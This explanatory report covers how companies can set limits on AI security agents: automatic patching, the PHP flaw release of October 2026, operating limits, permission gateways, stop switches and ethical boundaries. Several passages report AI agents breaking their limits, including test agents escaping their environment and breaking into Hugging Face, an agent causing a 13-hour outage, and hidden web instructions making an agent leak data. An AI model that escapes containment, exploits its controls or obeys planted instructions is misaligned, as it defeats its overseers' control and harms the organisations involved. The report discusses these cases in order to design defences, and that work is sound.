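Suppose an online shop's program crashes when a customer enters a certain malformed discount code, and an attacker could use the crash to take over the server. An agent would deal with this in five steps:

1. Find the flaw. The agent reads the code or feeds the program unusual inputs until one makes it crash. It keeps that input, so anyone can repeat the crash.
2. Write a fix. The agent changes the code that reads discount codes.
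3. Confirm that the flaw is gone. The agent enters the malformed code again, and the changed program should reject it without crashing.
4. Confirm that everything else still works. The agent runs the shop's 400 existing tests, which place orders, apply discounts and issue refunds.
5. Release the fix. The company installs the new version on the servers that customers use, usually on a few of them first.

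Writing the fix takes the most judgement, but the next two steps catch many mistakes within minutes. In the earlier cost formula, tests take the place of the reviewer who stops a share r of wrong actions, and they work as well on the six-hundredth patch as on the first.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in which nobody could help the systems, was an early demonstration that software could by itself do everything short of releasing a patch. Trail of Bits (2025), the runner-up, writes that teams scored points for finding flaws, proving they existed and patching them correctly, with rewards for speed and accuracy.

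The seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code and took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together they found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, or 80%. The 68% mentioned earlier is the share of all 63 planted flaws that they patched, although one line of DARPA's announcement describes it as a share of those found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

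DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task, not per repaired flaw. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any scoring success as a task, including a proof that a flaw exists. It lists total spending of about $359,000, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. The teams repeated one another's work, so a single system would probably cost less per patch.

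The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11. All 11 patches were for Java programs, and none of the six flaws in C programs got a patch. Three of the patches came without an input that triggers the flaw, so nobody could confirm those repairs by running the same input again.

*PatchIsland* (2026), which presents an automatic repair system, reports that the organisers checked the submitted patches by hand after the contest, as well as using automatic tests. *SoK* (2026), a systematic study of the contest, found a persistent gap between what the techniques could do and how reliably the systems ran.

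### Repair agents since the contest

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a repair agent called CodeMender two months after the final. CodeMender writes a patch, then automatically checks that it fixes the cause of the flaw and doesn't break anything else. Only patches that pass go to a human reviewer. TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities* reports that Google had contributed 72 of CodeMender's fixes to open-source projects in six months. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it, according to SecurityBrief. The 72 fixes don't include patches that reviewers or projects turned down, so the figure isn't a success rate.

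Google later connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its service for finding flaws in open-source programs by feeding them unusual inputs. According to Google's *From finding to fixing*, the combined system looks for a flaw's cause, writes a patch and sends it to the program's maintainers, who decide whether to accept it.

| System or team | What AI does | Where a person is still needed |
|---|---|---|
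| AI Cyber Challenge systems, 2025 | Find flaws, prove them, write patches and submit them | After submission, when organisers check the patches |
| CodeMender, 2025 | Writes and tests patches | Before a patch leaves Google, and again when maintainers decide whether to accept it |
| OSS-Fuzz with CodeMender | Finds the flaw and its cause, writes the patch | When maintainers decide whether to accept it |
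| PHP's security team, October 2026 | Checks reports and groups those with the same cause | For the verdict on every report and the work on every patch |

Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but maintainers still decide what goes into their software. A ready-made patch saves them from writing the fix, but they still have to understand it because they will have to answer users' complaints about it and build on it for years. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) describes an influx of AI-assisted reports and proposed changes for PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Between July and October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce.

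A machine could take over part of this work by rejecting reports whose example doesn't reproduce the flaw. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), PHP's team instead gives no verdict until a member has read the report and tried to reproduce the flaw. This takes longer, but a badly written report can describe a real flaw.

### What a passing test leaves out

The agent might repair the online shop by rejecting any discount code longer than 20 characters. The malformed code no longer causes a crash, and all 400 tests pass. But a partner company has sold vouchers with 24-character codes, which no test covers. The shop learns of the mistake when angry customers call. The software that reads gift cards has the same flaw, but the agent's check doesn't reveal it because it only covers discount codes.

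More tests help only if they cover something new. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 20 are wrong. Fifteen break something that a test covers, and five break something that no test covers. The tests catch the 15, leaving 85 patches, of which five, or about 6%, are wrong. Running the same tests again won't find those five. If the agent also writes the new tests, it may well overlook the cases it missed when it wrote the patches.

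The shop could do better by replaying last month's orders through the old and new versions and comparing the results. This would expose the voucher problem if anyone had used a voucher that month. The shop could also have a second agent search the rest of the program for the same mistake. But a marketing manager who sold the vouchers would see the problem in a one-sentence description of the fix, so a short human review is still worth the delay when a change affects what customers can do.

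### Why isolating a server is different

Chismon finds that defence lacks a clear sign of success, and the same is true of containment. But an agent that isolates the file server at 2 a.m. can still check some of its work. It can confirm that the server is off the network, that customers can still pay and that an analyst can reconnect the server. These checks show whether the agent isolated the server properly, but not whether the company needed it isolated, because nobody can observe what would have happened that night if the server had stayed connected.

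Testing containment on a copy doesn't help much either, because its benefits and harms occur only on the real system. The agent can break a copy of the shop's program without affecting customers, but isolating a copy of the file server neither stops the intruder nor shows what the night shift would lose.

### The PHP fixes of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let attackers take over web servers. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of them to 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs while fixing a problem an outside audit had found. The team drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking existing programs, making servers easier to crash, or forcing changes to many third-party add-ons.

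Tests can show which programs a fix would break, but not whether breaking them is worth it. The team made decisions by consensus, and nobody had yet shown that an attacker could exploit the flaw, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay a structural failure and has begun moving to majority decisions.

The missing exploit had misled people, because failing to build a working attack doesn't prove that a flaw is harmless, even though building one proves that it's dangerous. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, Mihail Kirov, who worked on the 2024 audit, recalls filing one of two related problems as a crash. Tolmo sells repair agents, so it gains if readers conclude that people are too slow. But the foundation also reports that the first signs appeared in 2024 and that there was no fix for two years.

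Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme gives open-source projects access to restricted security models. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP under that programme on July 30. Pearlman (2026) writes in *PHP2Shell* that Calif's researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol. They reported a working attack on August 11, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The fix still took about ten weeks and, by Pearlman's account, changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

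The developers planned to release the fix on October 22, so that everyone could update when the flaws became public. Two days earlier, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies spread after Calif deleted it. On the morning of October 21, the software distributor Chainguard published packages containing the fix, which attackers could study while everyone else waited for the release, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The developers released the fix a day early. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) reports that Daniel Scherzer pushed the changes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours of sleep.

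Britain had 32 government services offline and four partly unavailable, mainly as a precaution while staff installed updates, according to Sky News, cited in Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026). France's interior ministry took down all its websites, and Finland's state IT provider disconnected public services. Other operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to confirm it was installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

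By October 30, the feared wave of mass hacks had largely failed to happen, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security*. Nobody can say how much of that was due to the shutdowns. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. A site owner who went offline and escaped attack can't tell whether going offline made the difference, and the same is true of the agent that isolated the file server.

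### Which decisions could have been automatic

Judged by whether a machine could test the result and whether someone could undo a mistake, the decisions in the PHP episode come out differently:

| Decision | Could a machine have made it safely? |
|---|---|
| Finding servers that run PHP, and their versions | Yes, because the search changes nothing |
| Choosing between competing fixes | No, because the choice was about whose programs to break |
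| Releasing the fix early | No, because nobody can take a release back |
| Installing the fix on a website | Usually, if the agent tests the site and can restore the old version |
| Taking a website offline | Only if its owner has already decided that the site can be down |

An agent could most easily have helped by finding the servers. With an up-to-date list, it could have saved many operators much of that day without touching any website.

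Deciding when to release required a judgement about disputed evidence. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified publishing early. Eric L. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up. According to InfoQ, Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release, but that doesn't show that any attack succeeded. An agent could have gathered this evidence. But releasing early also exposed every site that wasn't ready to update, and no test on a copy would have shown how many sites that was.

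Companies already install some urgent fixes without asking each website's owner. When the developers of WordPress, a program for running websites, fixed a critical flaw in July 2026, they turned on forced updates for affected versions, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). After the PHP release, the hosting company Upsun automatically restarted customers' applications with the repaired version, according to its *Critical PHP security patches*. Neither update needed an AI agent, but an agent would help most where websites differ, for example by checking that a shop can still take payments after the update and restoring the old version if it can't.

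Some sites had no official fix to install because they ran versions of PHP that its developers no longer repair. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000, or about 15%, used such versions. Upgrading a site to a supported version can break it, so an agent should test the upgrade on a copy first and ask the owner about anything that stops working.

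Installing the fix also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. The NCSC told organisations that couldn't update or disconnect immediately to look for signs of a break-in before updating. An agent that tested only whether the flaw was gone would report success even if an attacker still controlled the server.

For sites that couldn't be updated, the NCSC advised temporary protections, or disconnection if those were impossible or too slow. An agent could follow those steps in sequence, but how long a site can be offline depends on its purpose. A council could probably take its news page offline overnight, but not the page where residents report gas leaks.

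Two days after the emergency release, another serious PHP flaw became public. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that this one got no emergency patch, and *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP was still preparing the update on November 19. An agent ordered to disconnect a site whenever it had a critical flaw without a fix could have kept it offline for nearly four weeks.

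## Setting an agent's boundaries in advance

An order to disconnect every site that has an unfixed critical flaw is a poor advance rule because it has no exceptions and no end date. People who want agents to act without step-by-step approval think companies can write much better rules. They want people to decide what the agent is for, what it may do and when it must ask, and then let it act freely within those limits.

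In 7AI's *Human-Driven, AI Execution*, a healthcare security leader writes that keeping people in charge "does not mean I need to approve every action". The leader sets the objective and boundaries, defines what a finished investigation looks like, and then doesn't watch the agents constantly. 7AI sells security agents, so it gains from publishing this view. Steve Tidwell, a threat-management director in the aerospace and defence industry, takes a similar position and wants people to audit rules instead of individual actions. The World Economic Forum's *Is this how to prepare for an agentic AI driven future?* (2026) predicts that the organisations that succeed with agents will "earn autonomy", meaning they can see what their agents do, set clear limits for them, and check and reverse their decisions where necessary.

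Rules let people make decisions before an incident, when they have more time. A SOC manager can write the rule for the file server on a weekday afternoon, with the warehouse manager in the room, and test it on last year's incidents before it takes effect. An analyst paged at 3 a.m. can't do any of this. One careful decision also covers every later case of the same kind.

The healthcare leader's own example is less persuasive. The leader told an agent to search the network for a particular group of attackers, their affiliates and their usual methods, and the agent found nothing. That is often correct, but an agent that had missed intruders would have reported the same result. Searching also changes nothing on the network, so few people would have asked to approve it. The example therefore provides little evidence about whether the same arrangement would work for isolating a server.

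### What a decision framework contains

A decision framework needs six parts. This table fills them in for the file server, with invented rules:

| Part | What people decide | Entry for the file server |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the agent should achieve, and what counts as a cost | Limit the loss of files, and count each hour without access as a loss too |
| Actions | What the agent may do, and what it may never do | May suspend a process, lock an ordinary account or isolate the server; may never delete backups or logs |
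| Conditions | When and where it may do each of these | May isolate the server only if the IT calendar is up to date and shows no migration |
| Escalation | When it must ask, whom, and what it does meanwhile | If it can't read the calendar, suspend the renaming process and page the on-call analyst |
| Stop | Who can halt it, and how | The on-call analyst or the IT duty manager, through either of two separate systems |
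| Review | Who checks its work and the rules, and when | The SOC manager checks each isolation the next morning and the rules every quarter |

The objective needs particular care, because an agent may achieve it in a way nobody wanted. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates to avoid restarts. A security agent told to close alerts quickly could dismiss them without much investigation, and one told to contain every attack within a minute could isolate anything that looked odd.

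Nobody can foresee every case, so it matters what the agent does when no rule applies. If the company lists only forbidden actions, the agent may do anything the company forgot to forbid. If it lists permitted actions instead, the agent must refer anything else to a person, which takes time but is usually safer. The agencies recommend "do-not-do" rules, which are still useful alongside a list of permitted actions because they stop someone in a hurry from adding log deletion to that list.

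Having the agent ask by default doesn't help when people fail to foresee something about a familiar system. A rule that lets the agent isolate any office laptop clearly covers the one the surgeon borrowed, so the agent would isolate it without asking and cause harm. Better wording wouldn't prevent this unless the agent could find out who was using the laptop and why. Splunk's *AI Should Guide, Not Decide*, from another security vendor, says AI should make decisions only where people can define the acceptable actions well enough. Elsewhere, a company has to keep a person in the decision or accept some mistakes. The better choice depends on how much harm a mistake could do, which the NCSC's five factors help to estimate.

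Many organisations haven't written down any rules yet. Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* cites a 2026 SANS survey in which 41% of organisations said they used generative AI for security under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy.

### Limits borrowed from driverless cars

Regulators of driverless cars use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. SecODD, the framework that Kang and colleagues propose, applies the same idea to security agents. It describes anything an agent might do by four facts:

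- A, the asset it affects, such as a laptop or a user's account
- T, the time, such as normal operation or a maintenance window
- D, the sensitivity of the data involved
- P, the defensive response, such as raising an alert or isolating a machine

The company then declares which combinations of the four it authorises:

ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

The right-hand side is the set of all possible combinations, and the authorised ones are a subset of it. Three kinds of asset, two kinds of time window, two levels of data and four responses give 48 combinations to decide on.

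Combinations can express rules that four separate lists can't. Suppose a company lists file servers as permitted assets, migration nights as permitted times and isolation as a permitted response. Together, the lists would let the agent isolate a file server during a migration. With combinations, the company can let the agent isolate a file server on ordinary nights but only suspend a process on migration nights. However, combinations require many more decisions. Fifty kinds of asset, six time windows, four levels of data and twelve responses make 14,400 combinations, so a company has to group most of them and write individual rules only for the exceptions.

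Kang and colleagues give this example for a company's SOC, here in plainer words:

| | Authorised | Forbidden | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers outside live operations; accounts in closed test environments | Roles that control access to live systems; services that customers use | It may isolate machines or revoke access in the authorised group; two people must approve this in the forbidden group |
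| Times | Supervised normal operation; approved periods with few changes | Maintenance, migrations, software releases and periods when the company bans changes | It stops containing threats by itself if information about planned changes is missing or out of date |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets | It needs explicit advance permission for sessions that touch sensitive data |
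| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic down, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation; change policies across several organisations | A forbidden response counts as a breach in the paper's accountability model |

For assets, the table uses "forbidden" to mean that two people must approve, but for responses it means that the agent must not act at all. A company that copies the table should use separate words for "ask" and "never", because an agent or an engineer could easily confuse the two meanings.

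SecODD also allows temporary exceptions. The agent may be allowed to isolate a live system that the ordinary limits protect if there are strong signs of ransomware and a fresh attestation, typically a recent cryptographic proof that software is running unmodified. This makes sense when ransomware is destroying files, but it is risky for the file server because a migration can produce the same signs. The attestation wouldn't help distinguish the two, since all the software involved in a migration may be unmodified. Such an exception therefore needs evidence that harmless work doesn't produce.

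### Four states, and the chance to step in

The authorised combinations determine what an agent may do, and a control state determines how much a person is involved when it does it. SecODD has four:

- s₀, advisory: the agent proposes an action and a person decides.
- s₁, reversible automated: the agent acts alone, provided that someone can reverse the action within a set time. Quarantining a single machine is an example.
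- s₂, high-impact automated: the agent takes a serious action that the company authorised in advance, such as freezing the account that a critical program runs under. A person must review it afterwards.
- s₃, halt: the agent stops work and keeps only a minimum of authority.

Events such as an alarm, an override or a failed check on a software update can move the agent from one state to another.

The high-impact state is hard to reconcile with the Five Eyes agencies' advice that a person should approve every high-impact action before the agent takes it. Kang and colleagues reduce the conflict by requiring two people to approve high-impact actions that affect identities, services for customers or policies shared by several organisations. This leaves few high-impact actions for the agent to take alone.

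Acting first and letting a person reverse the action later works only if someone is there to reverse it. SecODD measures this as a probability:

P_int(s, t) = the chance that a qualified person can override the agent within the time limit, given control state s and time t

A company can estimate the chance that a person could override an agent in time from records of who was on call, how quickly they acknowledged pages and whether the override system was working. Suppose the analyst responds in time to 95% of pages by day and 70% at night, and the override system works 95% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance of a timely override is about 90% by day and 67% at night. The company may have documented the same human oversight for both shifts, but about a third of overrides at night would fail or come too late.

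Kang and colleagues suggest that an agent's human oversight should pass an audit only if at least 95% of overrides come within the time limit, a standard that neither shift in this example would meet. They present 95% as a default that each company can change, and they don't derive it from evidence about harm. A company can set a better standard based on the damage a mistake does. If an hour of downtime on the payment server costs $250,000, a ten-minute limit allows about $42,000 of damage per mistaken isolation, plus the cost of reconnecting the server.

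When the chance of a timely override is low, returning the agent to the advisory state may not help, because an analyst who is too slow to override it will also be too slow to approve its proposals. The company can instead pay for better night cover or restrict the agent to milder actions. The chance of a timely override also doesn't reflect whether the analyst would make the right decision, so an analyst who answers every page within a minute and accepts whatever the agent has done would score very well.

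### The file server within limits

Kang and colleagues test SecODD on their case of an agent that mistakes an approved migration for ransomware. While in the reversible state, the agent cuts off the server, ends users' sessions and freezes the account the server's software runs under. Customers lose a service as a result.

In the paper's audit of this case, the logs are complete, a person could have intervened in time and the company could reverse the isolation. The action fails only on the operating limits, because the company had not included the migration in them. But an auditor needs to know exactly what the limits were, because the fix depends on it. If they never mentioned migrations, the isolation was within the limits as written, and someone has to rewrite them. If they ruled out migration nights, as the paper's example table does, the rule was fine but the agent couldn't see the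 calendar, and someone has to connect it.

The paper recommends three changes. The agent should drop to the advisory state when information about planned changes is missing, find two independent signs of ransomware before containing anything, and lose its authority after repeated false positives on the same kind of critical system.

Requiring two signs greatly reduces wrong isolations if the signs are independent. Suppose each sign appears in 90% of ransomware attacks and 5% of migrations. Both would then appear in 81% of attacks but only 0.25% of migrations, so the agent would miss more attacks but make far fewer wrong isolations. Fast renaming and heavy disk use are not independent, because a migration produces both, so seeing them together proves little. It would be better to combine the renaming with files that no longer open, or with a login from an unfamiliar country.

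With these changes, the agent could handle the file server in one of three ways overnight. If the calendar is current and empty, and the renamed files won't open, the agent isolates the server and pages the analyst, who can reconnect it. If the calendar lists a migration and the files open normally, the agent leaves the server alone. If the agent can't read the calendar, it drops to the advisory state and waits for a person.

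An attacker could exploit the situation on the third night by first taking the calendar offline, which would limit the agent to giving advice, and then encrypting files. The company can remove much of this risk by letting the agent take one mild action, such as suspending the renaming process, even when the calendar is unavailable. A wrong suspension during a migration might take up an hour of the engineers' time, but a night of unhindered ransomware would do much more damage.

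SecODD has only been tried on paper. Kang and colleagues wrote both the framework and the two cases they applied it to, so it's not surprising that the framework finds the faults they put in the cases. They call their pass and fail marks illustrative and report no measurements from a working SOC. The definitions are useful for writing rules, but the paper doesn't show that companies with such rules have fewer outages.

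### When a bad rule applies everywhere

In the paper's other case, staff log in with a password and a one-time code from a phone. The codes work only if the phone's and server's clocks match. After maintenance, the server's clock is wrong and the codes start failing. The agent interprets the burst of failed logins as an attack with stolen passwords and revokes everyone's credentials.

A good objection to setting rules in advance is that a bad rule produces the same error in every case it covers. A person making the same mistake might lock a dozen accounts before colleagues began to call, but an agent can lock out the whole company in that time. Careful drafting only partly answers this objection, because careful people also write bad rules.

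To limit the damage, Kang and colleagues would bar the agent from carrying out a company-wide revocation without approval from both a SOC supervisor and the owner of the login system. During maintenance or a clock fault, the agent would use milder measures, such as limiting login attempts or asking for another proof of identity. They also fault the imaginary company for not capping how many accounts one decision could affect. With a cap of 25, the same mistake would lock out 25 people and then page someone.

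Before a new rule takes effect, a SOC can also replay it against last year's logs and count how often it would have fired on harmless days. This catches a clock fault if one occurred last year, but not a kind of fault the company has never had, so the cap is still necessary.

### Instructions and enforced limits

A company can instruct an agent never to isolate the backup server, or it can give the agent's account no permission to isolate it. The instruction works only if the model reads, understands and follows it, but the permission limit applies whatever the model does.

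In interim guidance published on August 20, 2026, the NCSC recommends using both. For the instructions, it advises organisations to write down which activities are in and out of scope, including "red lines" that the agent must not cross, and to tell the agent when to stop and ask for approval. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes the agency's warning that an agent "does not have common sense" and may take its goals literally.

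An agent can also lose instructions during a long task. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software often summarises the earlier part of a task to make room for more. An agent told at the start of an investigation never to isolate the backup server may, hours later, be working from a summary that omits this instruction. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions but tells organisations not to rely on prompting alone. It also advises against relying solely on the safeguards that model makers build in, because attackers can bypass them.

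The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and can write to almost any file. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the employee isn't one of the IT staff who should be able to order this. An instruction to protect the logs might have stopped it, but running the agent under an account that couldn't write to them would have worked however persuasive the request was.

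In practice, a company can enforce limits by putting a gateway between the agent and the tools it uses. For the file server, it might work like this:

1. The agent sends a request to isolate the server, under an identity that belongs only to that agent.
2. The gateway, an ordinary program with no language model in it, checks whether this agent may isolate this kind of server.
3. It reads the calendar and counts how many machines the agent has already isolated.
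4. It carries out the request, refuses it or sends it to a person.

The gateway can hold the password for the isolation tool and add it to approved requests, so the agent never sees it. The NCSC recommends handling credentials this way where possible. It also recommends short-lived credentials in general, so that a stolen one soon stops working.

Separate identities also help when something goes wrong. If three agents share an administrator's account, the log shows only that the administrator isolated a server at 2 a.m. If each has its own account, the analyst can see which agent did it and switch off that one while the others continue. Some sellers also divide the work among agents. *Agentic AI Security Guardrails*, from Torq, which sells automation for SOCs, recommends that an email security agent have no access to the systems that manage identities or the network. An attacker who misleads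 that agent with a planted email could then make it mishandle email but couldn't use it to lock accounts.

Isolation limits what the agent can contact. The NCSC wants every agent to run in a sandbox, with network access denied unless the task needs it. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) lists four levels from the guidance. At level 1 the agent can reach the whole internet, at level 2 only an approved list of destinations, at level 3 only the AI model's own service, and at level 4 nothing outside the sandbox, because the model runs inside it. A security agent that looks up threat reports from two suppliers needs level 2 with a very short list.

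Even an agent that can only read files needs these limits. Heaton points out that it can still leak private data if it reads text from outsiders and can connect to the internet. Hidden instructions on a web page could make it put some of that data into the next address it visits. This is a particular risk in a SOC, where agents can also read records of the company's own weaknesses.

Enforced limits work only if people set them correctly. *AI agents behaving badly*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, relays a press report that an engineer at Amazon's cloud business let an AI agent try to fix a problem in December 2025, and that the agent disrupted a cost-analysis system for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, meaning a wrongly set permission, and that any tool or person could have caused the same trouble. If Amazon is right, a better-behaved model might have avoided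 the outage, but the permission would still have been wrong.

A gateway also can't check whether the agent has a good reason for a request. It can confirm that the calendar is empty and that the agent is under its cap, but not that the agent read the right logs. Companies still need clear instructions for choices within the limits, such as whether to suspend a process or isolate the server when both are permitted.

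### Agents that cross their limits

An agent may also find a way around an enforced limit. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until about a week later, because its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

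OpenAI was testing these agents on attacks, without the safeguards it puts on its public products, so the incident doesn't show how often an ordinary security agent would do something similar. But it does show that a limit isn't secure just because it sits outside the model. The NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, and recommends several layers of isolation, each checked regularly. Security agents deserve extra caution because finding weaknesses in computer systems is often part of their job.

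Someone or something other than the agent has to check that it stays within its limits. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with system logs the agent can't write to. If the agent reports two isolations but the network equipment recorded nine, the monitoring should alert an analyst within minutes. Detection alone isn't enough. In UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*, the NCSC's Whitehouse calls for strong safeguards from the outset, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected.

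### Stopping an agent

The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Ending the agent's program may not be enough, so the NCSC also recommends ways to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the AI model. Kang and colleagues want at least two independent ways to halt an agent. The second is needed if the first runs through a network that the agent has just isolated.

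Few organisations seem ready for this. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people who work in auditing, governance, security, privacy and new technology (*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026). Asked how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% didn't know, 32% thought it would take up to 60 minutes and 7% thought longer. Of all respondents, 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

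These answers measure what the respondents know, and a privacy officer may not know about a switch that the SOC tests every month. The poll also covers AI systems in general, and ISACA sells training in governing them. But the people most likely to need the switch should know about it, and even the better answer isn't very reassuring for a security agent, because one that wrongly isolates a laptop every ten seconds will isolate 360 in an hour.

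Halting a security agent creates problems that halting a chatbot doesn't. Machines that the agent has isolated stay isolated, so analysts need a list of its actions still in force and a way to undo them without the agent. The company also loses part of its defence, so an attacker may provoke the agent into misbehaving to get it halted. A company should therefore decide in advance who would take over the agent's work. If nobody can, it may be better to remove the agent's power to isolate machines and let it keep investigating than to halt it.

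### Widening and withdrawing authority

A company can give an agent very little authority at first and add more as evidence accumulates. In Security Management, Tidwell proposes four stages for doing this. The company first registers the agent and learns its normal behaviour, then lets it make recommendations that a person must approve. Next, the agent works alone in a few closed-off workflows, where planted fake files reveal whether it opens files it has no reason to open. Finally, it works independently, with automatic switches that cut off its authority if its behaviour looks abnormal. Tidwell doesn't address the hardest decision, which is how good an agent's record must be to move up a stage.

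The easiest way to gather evidence is to run a trial in which the agent can't act. It receives the same alerts as the analysts and records what it would have done. The next day, the SOC checks each proposed isolation against what the machine was doing. This is a good way to find wrong isolations, because somebody usually knows if the suspicious activity was legitimate, such as a migration. The trial can't show whether the correct isolations would have stopped the attackers. Attackers also have no reason to provoke mistakes from an agent that can't act, so the trial will probably underestimate how often they succeed in doing so once it can.

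The number of proposals matters more than the length of the trial. If an agent proposes 60 isolations and all are correct, its true error rate could still be about 5%. If it proposes 300 and all are correct, the rate is probably below 1%.

An agent's first powers should be narrow, such as isolating up to five office laptops at a time. The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are watching, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This is sensible, but companies often schedule migrations overnight to avoid disturbing staff, so an agent with a perfect daytime record may never have encountered one. Before extending the agent's hours, the SOC should replay the logs of earlier migration nights and check what the agent would have done.

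Reviews should cover the rules as well as the agent, because rules become outdated. For example, an engineer might turn a test server into a live one without telling the SOC. Comparing the agent's list of systems with actual network traffic every week would catch many such cases. An agent could do the comparison, as long as a person makes any changes to the list. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC wants organisations to reassess regularly whether an agent's autonomy still fits the risk they are willing to take.

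Withdrawing an agent's authority should be much easier than granting it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unexpectedly, and Kang and colleagues would suspend an agent's power to act whenever a rehearsal of undoing its actions fails or takes too long. Because change boards can be slow, as in Saxton's account of British government bodies, the analyst on duty should be able to remove a power immediately, even if a board still decides whether to grant new ones.

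An attacker may provoke false positives just before the real attack, to get the agent's authority to act alone withdrawn. The SOC should therefore treat an automatic withdrawal as a possible sign of an attack and page someone. After that, the agent should continue to investigate and propose actions, so that analysts can still use its work and judge when it is fit to act alone again.

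## Ethical and legal limits on defensive action

The cost formula from the argument about speed counts the harm a wrong action does to the company. It leaves out harm to anyone else unless the company chooses to include it, and a company under attack has little reason to do so. Some limits should therefore hold even when crossing them would stop the attack.

There is also a statistical case for limits without exceptions. Suppose crossing a limit is justified in one case in 1,000, and an agent may cross it whenever it judges that the situation justifies doing so. The agent recognises 95% of the justified cases but also sees a justification in 2% of the others. In 1,000 cases, it would cross the limit about 21 times, and about 20 of those crossings would be wrong. Attackers could cause more mistakes by faking a justification. Exceptions make more sense where good reasons for them are common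 or the agent is very accurate.

### A hospital's hijacked server

A laboratory tests blood for a hospital. The laboratory's security agent finds an attacker using a hijacked hospital server to break into the laboratory's records. The hospital sends urgent test orders from the same server. The agent could stop the attack by knocking the server offline or by refusing all traffic from it, but either could delay a patient's test.

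The hospital never agreed to be harmed in the laboratory's defense, and nobody there can object if the agent acts without asking. The agent also can't see what else the server does, which may include running the pharmacy. These are good reasons to prohibit the agent from ever harming outsiders. But if the attacker wipes the laboratory's records, the hospital also loses its test results, so blocking the server for twenty minutes may do less harm, even to the hospital.

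I would be a mistake to treat the two actions alike.

It matters where a defensive action takes effect. Knocking out the server damages someone else's machine, and the laboratory can almost always protect itself without doing that. Refusing traffic takes effect at the laboratory's own firewall, and any organisation has to be able to block traffic to its own network.

A company could forbid its agent to change or overload any machine the company doesn't own, but let it block traffic from outside. If an attack came through a listed partner, such as a hospital, the agent would block only the attacker's connections and phone the partner. If it couldn't separate the attack from legitimate traffic, such as the hospital's test orders, it would ask a person what to do.

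### A monitor beside a hospital bed

Suppose a security agent works for a hospital where malware has infected a bedside monitor and is scanning for other monitors on the ward. If the agent isolates the monitor, its alarm will still sound at the bedside but won't reach the nurses' station. Leaving it connected may let the malware spread to 30 other monitors.

A flat ban on endangering life can't settle what the agent should do here, because either course might endanger someone. The ban is attractive because reconnecting the monitor won't help a patient who has died, and the agent doesn't know how ill this patient is. But leaving the monitor connected is also a choice, and it might endanger 30 patients.

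The hospital can do better by banning a specific action. The agent may never fully disconnect a device attached to a patient, but it may block every connection except the one that carries alarms to the nurses' station. This stops the attack from spreading and keeps the alarm working. The agent then pages the ward, and a nurse who can stay at the bedside or fetch a spare monitor decides whether to isolate the device completely.

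This only works if technicians have tested the restriction on a spare monitor, since some devices may fail when they lose a connection. The agent should also assume that every device on the hospital's clinical list is attached to a patient unless the ward has recorded it as free.

### Reading staff messages

An employee's account downloads 4,000 customer records on a Friday evening. The employee may be stealing them or preparing a report for the sales director. The employee's messages would probably show which.

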